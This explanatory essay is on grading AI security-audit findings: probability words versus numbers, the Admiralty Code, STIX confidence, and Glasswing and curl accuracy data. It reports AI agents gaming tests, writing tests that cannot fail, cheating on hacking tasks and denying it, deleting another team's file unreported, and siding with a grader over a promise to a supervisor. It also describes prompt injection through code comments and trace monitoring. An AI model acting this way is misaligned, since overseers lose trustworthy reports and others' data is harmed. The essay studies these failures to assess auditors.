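| Words and a range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The re-analysis raised every score but left the order almost unchanged. Only the brackets made a large difference, partly because many readers never looked at the other aids. Of those with the link, 47% clicked it, and 46% of those with the pop-up said they had used it. If an audit report explains its terms in an appendix, many readers will probably skip it too.

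Wintle and colleagues also found that readers disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about the positive terms. This matters for audits because most entries in a long list of unproven findings may be individually unlikely. Wintle and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the severity of an outcome changed how people read a probability word. "Likely" may therefore suggest a higher chance next to "critical" than next to "minor", even if the auditor meant the same probability both times.

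Neither analysis tested numbers without words. Mandel and Irwin (2021) did, in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, with 1,202 people in Canada and the US. They used NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. A finding at 85% is "likely" on this scale but "very likely" on the one US agencies use. Participants saw the scale and then read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report gave the probability either that half of them would survive or that half would die, and expressed it in words, as a numerical range, or both. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

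The average overlap with the NATO range was 40% for readers given only words, 72% for those given both words and numbers, and 75% for those given only numbers. Best estimates fell inside the range for 40% of the words-only group and 69% of each of the other groups. These figures exclude people who had seen a version of the scale without its numbers. The typical words-only reader put both "likely" and "unlikely" at around 50%, minutes after seeing a table that placed them on opposite sides of 50%. About 37% of the words-only group answered roughly fifty-fifty, compared with 9% of those given both and 6% of those given only numbers.

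Adding words to the numbers therefore did not help in this experiment, and it may do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of how people read the risks of a cancer treatment. Readers overestimated the risk when they saw "up to 1 in 10", and far more when the word "common" accompanied the figure.

Nearly a third of the people who saw only numbers still gave a best estimate outside the stated range, even though the range stayed on the screen while they answered. The experiments also measured whether readers understood the intended probability, not whether they made better decisions, and the studies did not test engineers reading audit findings. In both experiments, people who were better with numbers agreed somewhat more with the scale, so engineers might do better than the public, but they could also have habits from years of reading severity labels.

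Printing a range next to a word creates another ambiguity. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, but Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may take it as the analyst's own margin of uncertainty about this event. An analyst whose estimate is 75–85% can't express that well on the ICD 203 scale, because the range covers parts of two terms. Giving only numbers removes the ambiguity, because any range in the report is then the analyst's own.

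Auditors also have a reason to prefer a single number to a range. In experiments, people averaged and multiplied probabilities better with single numbers than with words, but ranges gave no such advantage. Readers of audit reports often need to multiply probabilities. If a flaw is "likely" to exist and, given that it exists, "likely" to be within an attacker's reach, the chance of both is anywhere from 30% to 64% on the ICD 203 scale. If the report instead gives 70% for each, the chance of both is 49%.

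### Probability and confidence in the probability

Two findings can both be rated 70% likely even though one estimate rests on more evidence than the other. ODNI separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. That confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

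AI audit tools such as Anthropic's scanner add to this confusion by using "confidence" to mean probability. A reader used to intelligence reports might think "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence.

The spring 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, showed that numbers alone don't prevent confusion. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) recounts that officials' estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and that President Obama said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Readers can't tell from conflicting numbers whether the experts had different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently.

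Separating likelihood from confidence has not worked well in practice. A paper written at the National Intelligence University in 2019 and released in 2024 calls the two measures "separate but not separable". The same factors affect both, since weak evidence should already make an analyst less sure that the event will happen. In the paper's example, an analyst writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then seems to take this back by adding that confidence in the judgement is low. The paper also says that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, that agencies disagreed about the criteria, and that analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default.

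For audits, a more useful second measure is how much the probability could change with further checking. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which reports survey experiments with 223 national security officials, treats responsiveness to new information as one part of confidence. An auditor can often estimate this responsiveness from the tests available.

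Take the pump finding and suppose the auditor gives it a 70% chance of being real. Suppose also that a simulator run would show the fault 95% of the time if the flaw is real and 2% of the time if it is not, perhaps because of a mistake in the set-up. If the fault appears, the probability becomes

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.02) ≈ 99%.

If it does not appear, the same calculation with 0.05 and 0.98 gives about 11%. One run would nearly settle the question.

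A timing flaw might also have a 70% chance of being real but, if real, appear only once in 100,000 attempts. After a hundred failed attempts to reproduce it, its probability would still be about 70%. Both findings deserve the same probability today, but a tester with one free afternoon should test the pump, because the result would be more informative.

This second measure is not independent of the first either. The probabilities a test might lead to must average out to the present one, because an auditor who expected the test to raise the estimate should already have raised it. A finding at 97% is therefore unlikely to move far, and the chance that a test will bring it down to 50% or lower is at most 6%. This is why "almost certain, low confidence" sounds odd. Near the middle of the scale, the probability has much more room to move, so the second measure adds information that the probability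 does not provide.

### False precision

Many people distrust numbers based on judgement. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, interviewed security experts about adding confidence ratings to warnings of cyberattacks. Almost all of them wanted a standard scheme, but one, who wanted agreed terms and methods, said that most such ratings give "a false sense of precision" when they rest on one analyst's opinion. An AI agent that reports "73.4%" after reading one file is open to the same complaint.

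Rounding deals with part of this, with almost no loss of accuracy. If the right figure is 73%, writing 75% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. How far to round depends on how fine a distinction the auditor can make. Kent thought eleven steps were too many, but Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of similar events can distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability. Steps of about ten percentage points therefore seem reasonable for a skilled human forecaster, though an agent's own record would have to justify them.

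Vague words leave the uncertainty in place, and on Kent's board they hid a disagreement of 60 percentage points. They are also harder to prove wrong than numbers. Mandel and Irwin mention a suggestion that people prefer words partly for this reason and partly because words are easier to produce. The second reason matters less when software writes the report.

Intelligence agencies have had mixed experience with numbers. According to a history published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. The agency also used letters to show confidence in the source material, according to the National Intelligence University, but later dropped the trial. A Canadian intelligence unit used numbers for longer, from 2004 to 2011, in phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff at first resisted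 numbers, especially percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them scientifically. Staff got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgements. This account comes from Barnes, who promoted the scheme.

The staff's worry was reasonable, and rounding does not resolve it. A reader should know whether "70%" means that 70 of the last 100 similar findings proved real or that a model produced the figure after reading the code. A short note in the provenance record can make this clear.

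### The pump finding in words and numbers

For the pump finding, the auditor should give a separate probability for each claim that affects the decision. The figures below are invented, and each is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | ICD 203 term | Probability | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump skips the dose limit check on retries | Likely | 70% | A simulator run, to about 99% or 11% |
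| Commands on a real ward fail before the check | Roughly even chance | 50% | Network logs, or a test on a pump set up as on the ward |
| The dose that gets through could injure a patient | Likely | 75% | A clinician's review of the drugs in use and any mechanical cap on the rate |
| All three | Unlikely | 26% | Any of the above |

The 70% weighs the agent's specific reading of the code against the chance that the motor's own controller contains a second check.

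The last row shows how much the choice between words and numbers can matter. "It is unlikely that this flaw could injure a patient on a real ward" is correct on the ICD 203 scale, but a busy manager might stop reading there. Few managers would ignore the same estimate if the sentence began "There is a 26% chance". Kent likewise noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that "improbable" makes it sound negligible.

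If the report must use words instead of numbers, auditors could write, "The pump likely skips the dose limit check on retries. This estimate is based on reading the code, and one simulator run would largely settle the question." In a numerical version, they would put the probability at 70% and give the updated probability for each of the two possible simulator results. Either version lets them include the finding in the report before the simulator run.

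Neither version shows how the auditor arrived at 70%. The figure may rest partly on the code the agent cited and partly on how often the agent's earlier findings proved real. An engineer who has already read the retry routine would want to see the two separately, to avoid counting the code as evidence twice.

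## The case for grading the auditor and the finding separately

Counting the code twice can change the answer substantially. Suppose half of the auditor's earlier findings proved real, so its record alone gives the pump finding even odds. Suppose also that a retry routine like the one it cites is 7/3 times as likely to appear when the flaw is real as when it is not. Multiplying the even odds by 7/3 gives 7 to 3, which is the auditor's 70%. An engineer who then reads the same routine and applies the same factor to the 70% arrives at 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the report had listed the record and the code separately, the engineer would have applied the factor once, to the record's 50%, and arrived at 70%.

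The best-known scheme for grading a source separately from its information is the Admiralty Code. A grader marks each intelligence report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, such as B2 or C4. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

### The letter and the number

*Admiralty Scale*, a version of the code for use in software, lists all twelve labels.

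| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Graders must judge the letter and the number independently, so any letter in this table can go with any number, whatever their rows, for 36 possible combinations. A story from a completely reliable source would get an A5 if it contradicted everything else known about the subject. If an informant with a history of false reports described a convoy and several other sources then confirmed it, the report would get an E1.

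The letter depends mainly on the source's track record. The US Army's definitions, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, require a history of complete reliability for an A. A source gets a B if there are minor doubts about it but its information has mostly been valid. C and D are hard to tell apart because both describe a source that has provided valid information before, with "doubts" for a C and "significant doubts" for a D. An E goes to a source with a history of invalid information. The definitions include no percentages, so two graders who agree that a source was right eight times out of ten can still choose different letters.

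F means that the grader knows too little about a source to choose any other letter. In the Army's words, the source "may or may not be reliable". Every new source starts at F, however reliable it later proves to be. Readers used to school grades can easily mistake F for the worst grade, and a simple filter can treat it that way too. *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*, a 2026 dogesec post about handling the code in software, gives the example of a filter that shows only reports with source reliability above C. That filter would hide every F source, which has no record yet, along with the D and E sources that have poor records.

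A 6 differs from a 5 in the same way. An older NATO text used 5 for information that contradicted earlier reports, and 6 for information so new that the grader had nothing to compare it with. In an audit, a 6 would serve the same purpose as Kent's unmodified "possible".

Supporters of separate grades like how much a reader can learn from them at a glance. pangearesearch, in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, explains that a B2 report comes from a source with a strong track record and fits other reporting, but that nobody has independently confirmed it. An engineer with forty findings could likewise see which came from an agent that is usually right and which have good evidence behind them. One probability per finding can't show this, because a weak argument from a good agent and a strong argument from a poor one may both come out at 60%.

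The agent's letter grade matters most when the evidence for a finding is weak. Suppose one agent's findings are real 30% of the time and another's are real 90% of the time. If a quick look at the code doubles the odds that a finding is real, the probabilities rise to 46% and 95%, so the agents' records still make a large difference. If instead the fault appears in the simulator run described earlier, which confirms 95% of real flaws and wrongly confirms 2% of false ones, the probabilities rise to about 95% and 99.8%. An engineer can then almost ignore the letter grade, as long as the agent did not write the test. Some tests that Cloudflare's agents wrote could not fail, and the result of such a test adds no evidence beyond the agent's record.

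Naming the source of each finding also helps when a source turns out to be unreliable. An informant code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked as a chemical engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme, invented claims that became significant evidence for the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. An agency that learns an informant has lied must find every judgement that relied on the informant's claims. An audit team would have to do the same with its findings if it learned that one version of an agent edits source code to make its exploits work. If every finding is labelled with its source, the team can find the affected ones with one search and regrade them.

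### What happened when people used the code

Graders find the independence rule hard to follow. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders mostly assigned codes with matching letters and numbers, such as A1, B2 and C3. If graders used only those codes, the number would add no information to the letter. Miron, Patten and Halpin reported in 1978 that graders may treat the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the other way round.

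Some matching between the two grades is legitimate, since a source with a good record should usually provide true information. But a reader of a B2 can't tell whether the 2 reflects the evidence or just the B. If it reflects the B, a reader who uses both characters counts the source's record twice, which is the mistake the code should prevent.

Readers also interpret these grades inconsistently. Samet (1975) gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they chose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack, based on one report about each camp, with grades such as A3 and C1. In the other, they assigned a probability to each of the 25 codes from A1 to E5. In a third of cases the answers conflicted, because the captain had given both codes the same probability or had given the higher probability to the code of the camp they had not chosen. The vast majority of the captains contradicted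 themselves at least some of the time.

Two more recent experiments tested how people weigh the letter against the number. One involved 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and the UK, and the other involved 175 members of the public in Canada and the US. Of the analysts, 62% already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the second group. Participants saw grades with no report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, and a good number raised them more when the letter was also good.

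The hardest grades to rank are A5, the least credible information from the best source, and E1, confirmed information from an unreliable one. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate but A5 as more trustworthy, even though they had been asked about the information, not the source. The public also rated A5 as more trustworthy but did not clearly separate the two on accuracy. Neither group was clearly more willing to use one than the other.

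If a 1 means that a test reproduces the flaw, an engineer should act on an E1 finding before an A5 finding. The experiments suggest that asking people which findings they trust could produce the opposite order, so an audit form that uses these grades should ask whether the finding is true.

Researchers had also expected people to give steadier ratings when the letter and the number agree, an idea known as the attribute consistency hypothesis. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked analysts for the same ratings twice and found support for it, since ratings of A1 and E5 changed less than ratings of A5 and E1. In the two later experiments, ratings instead changed least for moderately mismatched grades such as A3 and C1, and among the analysts they changed most for matching grades.

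The scoring method explains much of the disagreement. The 2023 method tended to record smaller errors for ratings near either end of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. When the later researchers rescored the 2023 data with their own method, the advantage for matching grades disappeared. But their method is slightly biased in the other direction, because it penalises extreme ratings. Two comparisons in the 2023 data avoid both problems by comparing C3, a matching grade in the middle of the scale, with A5 and with E1. Only the comparison with E1 showed a clear advantage for the matching grade, in a sample of at most 57 people. It is still unclear whether mismatched grades make people less consistent.

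All the participants in these two experiments judged rating codes with no intelligence attached. Samet's captains, who saw the codes with some plausible intelligence, gave more weight to the number than to the letter. Engineers usually have the cited source code in front of them, so they may behave more like the captains.

Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that fixed schemes like the Admiralty Code hide the grader's subjective judgement instead of improving it. They proposed replacing such schemes with guidelines that fit the situation. Graders would state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collect it, and revise the estimate as new information arrives. They would also routinely ask themselves a set of questions that Irwin and Mandel drew up. Much of this suits audits, where a new test can quickly change the assessment. However, a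 single probability of accuracy would again mix the source's record with the evidence, unless the report also gives the record.

### What counts as the source

A human informant is the same person from one report to the next, so a record built over years still applies. It is less clear what an AI auditor's record describes, because the same model may run next month in a different harness, with a different prompt, on a different kind of software.

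How often an AI agent cheats depends heavily on the model it runs on. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios.

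| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A single letter grade for all AI auditors would have to cover cheating rates from under 1% to over 60%. A grade for each developer would not help much, because the rates for Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even within one model line, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so the older version's grade would be too low for the newer one. The uncertainty ranges are wide, though (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between adjacent models in the table may be due to chance.

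A low cheating rate does not make a model a good auditor, since an honest agent can still misread code. The models also rank differently on different tests. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in the material it reads. An auditor reads a lot of code written by strangers, who could add a comment telling it to report nothing. A company might reasonably prefer a Gemini 4 model for auditing code from unknown contributors and a GPT-6.2 model for its own code. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

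Changing only the prompt can alter an agent's behaviour almost as much as changing the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. A run counted as cheating if, for instance, the agent looked up a published solution. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest one, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test. A model's record under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

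The harness matters because a stage that removes false findings changes the share of reported findings that are real. The type of system also matters, because an agent may have good knowledge of web applications but little of motor controllers.

An auditor's reliability depends on the type of claim. In Anthropic's Glasswing sample, the model was much better at finding real flaws than at rating their severity, and a single grade of "usually reliable" would hide this difference.

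The source of an AI finding is therefore a particular model version, harness and prompt, used to make one kind of claim about one kind of system. When any of these changes enough to affect the error rate, strict use of the code requires grading the source F again.

### How fast a record builds

Suppose a new agent reports 20 flaws in pump software, and engineers confirm all of them. Its true rate of valid findings could still be well below 100%. If the rate is p, the chance of 20 valid findings in a row is p to the 20th power. This falls to 5% when p is about 86%, so after a perfect start the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is above about 86%. For n valid findings out of n, the general formula is

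lower limit = 0.05^(1/n).

An agent needs 59 valid findings in a row to put the lower limit on its rate of valid findings above 95%, and 299 to put it above 99%. One mistake lowers the limit considerably, to about 78% for an agent with 19 valid findings out of 20.

A large AI company can collect such numbers quickly. In the trial of Anthropic's open-source scanner, 96 of 97 findings were real, counting duplicates, which puts the rate above about 95%. But that record comes from an early version of the scanner, so someone auditing a pump with a later version would be relying on a different source's record.

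These limits also hold only if the findings are independent and the engineers checked all of them or a random sample. Twenty reports of the same coding habit in twenty files may all be right or wrong together, so they count as little more than one report. If the engineers checked the easy findings first, the record applies only to easy findings. Neither the limits nor the record measures how many flaws the agent missed.

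A narrow definition of the source makes the shortage of data worse. A company that uses three model versions, two harnesses and two prompts on five types of system has 60 sources. With 600 checked findings, it averages 10 per source, and even 10 correct out of 10 gives a lower bound of only about 74% on the rate. Models also change faster than engineers can check findings. Gray Swan's list of recent model reports includes three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

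A team can grade a new source by counting part of a similar source's record. Suppose the previous version of an agent was right 90% of the time, and the team starts the new version with a record of 9 valid findings out of 10. If its own first 20 findings are all valid, the estimate becomes 29 out of 30, or 97%. If only 10 are valid, it falls to 19 out of 30, or 63%. The team has to judge how much of the earlier record to count, and it should count less when the new version differs more or the system is less familiar. The Admiralty Code has no letter for a new source with a good predecessor, although this will be the usual case for AI auditors.

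### A source's motive

Intelligence officers also want to know why an informant is talking. The letter grade covers both competence and honesty, but a source can have one without the other. Icard has proposed a grid that separates them, grading a source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and its information as true, indeterminate or false. Unlike an imprecise source, whose mistakes are random, a dishonest source makes mistakes where they serve a purpose.

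An AI model can pick up something like a motive from its training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to do what the grader rewards even when its developers want something else. This is hard to observe because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

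The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores the grader, its beliefs about the grader should make little difference to what it does.

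The models' beliefs about the grader had a large effect on their behaviour. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. It was also much stronger in a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing that version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

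The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released, but they do suggest how an auditor's record could mislead. An agent that learned to audit by submitting findings to an automated validator may have learned to find flaws, or to produce whatever the validator accepts. As long as the validator is right, the agent's record looks the same in both cases. The difference would appear on a ward-safety property that the validator cannot test, or with a customer whose prompt makes clear that they want a clean report. Nobody has yet run this experiment on auditors, but informants are known to tell each handler what that handler wants to hear.

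Højmark and colleagues also treat this tendency as depending on the kind of task, rather than as a fixed trait of the model. The same model might reason about graders when it works as an agent but not in ordinary chat, which is another reason to tie the letter grade to the kind of task.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough to establish whether it did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute looks for cheating by having another model read the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss cases. A company that wants to grade an agent's honesty would need similar records of what the agent did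 during each audit, as well as a tally of which findings proved real.

### From two characters to one number

Security companies already exchange graded information in a standard format, and its history shows what happens to a two-part grade when software requires a single number. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) describes the format, Structured Threat Information Expression, as a machine-readable language for exchanging information about cyber threats. A company might use it to report that a web address is malicious.

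The designers argued about confidence while writing version 2.1. Dave Cridland objected by email that the Admiralty Code could not fit into one confidence score. Keirstead (2016), of IBM, agreed that the format would need several measures but wanted to tackle them one at a time. Keirstead also suggested turning the letters into numbers, from 100 for A and 80 for B down to 20 for E, with −1 reserved for F, meaning unknown. Dean (2016) replied that one person may think highly of a source that another does not. If so, a letter needs the name of whoever assigned it.

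The following year Kelley, an analyst at the Center for Internet Security, circulated a proposal for an optional whole number from 0 to 100 expressing the producer's confidence that its data is correct. The number was to come with fixed conversions from other scales, including the number half of the Admiralty Code. dogesec gives the conversion used in the standard software library.

| Admiralty number | STIX confidence |
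|---|---|
| 1 – Confirmed by other sources | 90 |
| 2 – Probably true | 70 |
| 3 – Possibly true | 50 |
| 4 – Doubtful | 30 |
| 5 – Improbable | 10 |
| 6 – Truth cannot be judged | No value |

The letter disappears, so A2 and E2 both become 70. A 6 becomes an empty field, which looks the same as one that nobody filled in. The numbers are set by convention, so a 90 does not mean that 90% of the information graded 1 has proved true, although readers may well take it that way. An auditor might also write 90 after reading the code carefully, without confirmation from any other source, but a program that converts the 90 back to a 1 will label the finding "Confirmed by other sources".

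Other products simplify the number further. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* shows a conversion in which 30 to 69 becomes "Medium" and 70 to 100 becomes "High". "Doubtful" and "possibly true" therefore both become "Medium", and "probably true" and "confirmed" both become "High". An engineer who sees "High" can't tell whether anyone confirmed the information, though the product keeps the original number.

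Keeping the two parts separate is not technically difficult. OpenCTI, a platform for managing threat information, displays a source's reliability next to the 0–100 confidence level. However, it exports the reliability in its own field, which other products may not recognise. dogesec instead published twelve reusable labels, one for each letter and one for each number, that anyone can attach to an item in the standard format. With separate labels, nobody has to define all 36 combinations, and people can search by letter or number alone. An audit report could keep the parts separate with two fields, or three if it includes a probability.

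### The pump finding graded

The agent that audited the pump was right about half the time, but suppose it earned this record on web applications. It has no record on pump software, so its letter is F. The grader then gives each of the five claims a number, based on the evidence and without considering the agent.

| Claim | Grade | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| The pump skips the dose limit check on retries | F2 | The cited routine sends the stored command straight to the motor, but nobody has tested it |
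| Commands on a real ward fail before the check | F3 | Connections do drop, but nobody has looked at the ward's logs |
| The dose that gets through could injure a patient | F2 | An overdose of many pump drugs is dangerous, but there may be a mechanical cap on the rate |
| The flaw is new | F6 | The agent has not seen the manufacturer's list of known faults |
| The patch works | F3 | Moving the check is sensible, but nobody has run the patched version |

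These grades convey less than the probabilities did. The 70% for the flaw's existence and the 75% for injury both become a 2, and nobody can multiply the grades to find the chance that all the claims hold. The 6 is useful because it keeps readers from taking "new" as a considered judgement. The letter, which is the same in every row, means that the engineer shouldn't rely on the agent's reputation, but a short note would be more helpful: "The agent has no record on pump software. About half of its findings on web applications proved real." The engineer could then decide how much the web record should count for pump software.

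The top number needs a new definition for audits. The Admiralty Code's graders usually deal with events that nobody can repeat, so its 1 requires confirmation by other sources, but an engineer can run the pump software again. It would make more sense to give a 1 to a finding that someone other than the agent has reproduced on the named version, and to treat separately the question of when a second auditor's agreement counts as confirmation.

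If the simulator run shows the fault, the first claim becomes F1 and the engineer can fix the flaw regardless of the agent's record. The agent also has its first confirmed finding on pump software. By the formula above, one valid finding out of one gives a lower bound of only 5% on the agent's rate, so it keeps its F.

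## How often agents' findings are wrong, and in what way

If an agent has no track record on pump software, a record from elsewhere might be used instead. The largest public one comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and it has to be read separately for each kind of claim. Recent agents are usually right that something in the code is broken, but they are much less reliable about whether the fault matters for security and how badly. Their proposed fixes for complicated flaws may well not work.

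### Whether the flaw exists

By late May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 Glasswing findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The 90.6% that proved real were 1,587 findings, and the 62.4% that kept their rating were 1,094. If the 1,752 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of real findings would be

90.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.906 × 0.094 / 1,752), or about 89% to 92%.

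That range is narrow, but it only accounts for random sampling error, and Anthropic does not describe the 1,752 as a random sample. Reviewers may have started with the findings that were easiest to reproduce, or with projects whose maintainers answer quickly. If so, a smaller share of the 4,450 unassessed findings could be real. If that share is 70%, the rate for all 6,202 is 76%. Without any assumption about the unassessed findings, the rate could be anywhere from 26% to 97%. Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws applies the 62.4% to all 6,202, so it also assumes that the assessed findings are representative.

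By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public disclosure dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 (17%) and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2%. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier 90.6%, because it covers findings of every severity and from several Claude models.

"Confirmed" is also a broad category. It includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, either because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against or because they are in code that users rarely reach. Anthropic calls the number of confirmed findings only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to arrive.

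Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by November, or 12%. By May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to a copy of the dashboard's text on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026). A flaw may be real but still unpatched, since many of the reports are recent and volunteers have to write most of the fixes.

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 (63%) straight to maintainers without anyone outside the company checking them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The dashboard carries a warning that these reports may contain false positives. The 94.2% figure therefore doesn't describe most of what maintainers received.

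### What "withdrawn" means

Outsiders had little information at first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". Schneier's main objection was that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details.

Each entry in Anthropic's disclosure ledger begins as a hash, a string of fixed length that a program computes from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it and check that they haven't changed since the hash was made. Anthropic therefore can't rewrite a finding unnoticed, but the hash is no evidence that the finding was right.

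Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives these totals:

| Status in the ledger | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to the maintainer, not confirmed fixed | 2,096 | 76.6% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 9.0% |
| Fixed | 202 | 7.4% |
| Not yet reported to the maintainer | 191 | 7.0% |
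| Duplicate | 2 | 0.1% |

Anthropic was then reporting a true-positive rate of 91.4%. Garrity doubted it, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a withdrawn entry as one that is no longer active. Anthropic may have retracted the finding, discovered that it duplicated a known issue, or edited its details. Any edit produces a different hash, so even correcting a line number would leave one withdrawn entry and one new one. The 245 withdrawn entries are therefore an upper limit on the retractions up to that point. Withdrawing an entry is also quick, while a fix has to wait for a maintainer, so early in a project withdrawals could outnumber fixes even if nearly every finding were real.

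Outsiders see only the hash and a date for entries withdrawn before publication, so they can't tell how many of the 245 were false alarms. Anthropic could settle this by publishing why each one was withdrawn.

Garrity's other complaint, that the dashboard and the ledger disagree, is harder to answer. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger listed 202 as fixed, and their counts of public advisories also differed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which may account for some of the gap. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and three of the dashboard's totals had fallen since October because Anthropic found that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Anthropic was right to correct the totals publicly, but anyone who had used the October totals had used inflated figures.

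### Real bugs that are not security flaws

AI reports to the curl project have gone from worthless to mostly accurate. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides of an October talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first describes the worthless reports, which maintainers call slop. One typical report blamed a function that did not exist and described a crash that did not happen. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying for reports of security flaws, to remove the incentive to submit worthless ones.

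The reports resumed anyway, and Stenberg describes the new ones as technically correct and polished but "often wrong about security". Someone who knows the code can reject a report about an invented function at a glance, but these more plausible reports take hours or days to assess, and the fix is usually quick by comparison.

Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

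In the spring, Stenberg accepted an offer to have Mythos search curl for vulnerabilities. The model submitted five. According to Garrity, Stenberg judged three to be false positives, one to be a bug with no security consequence, and one to be a real vulnerability. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* also reported a single vulnerability.

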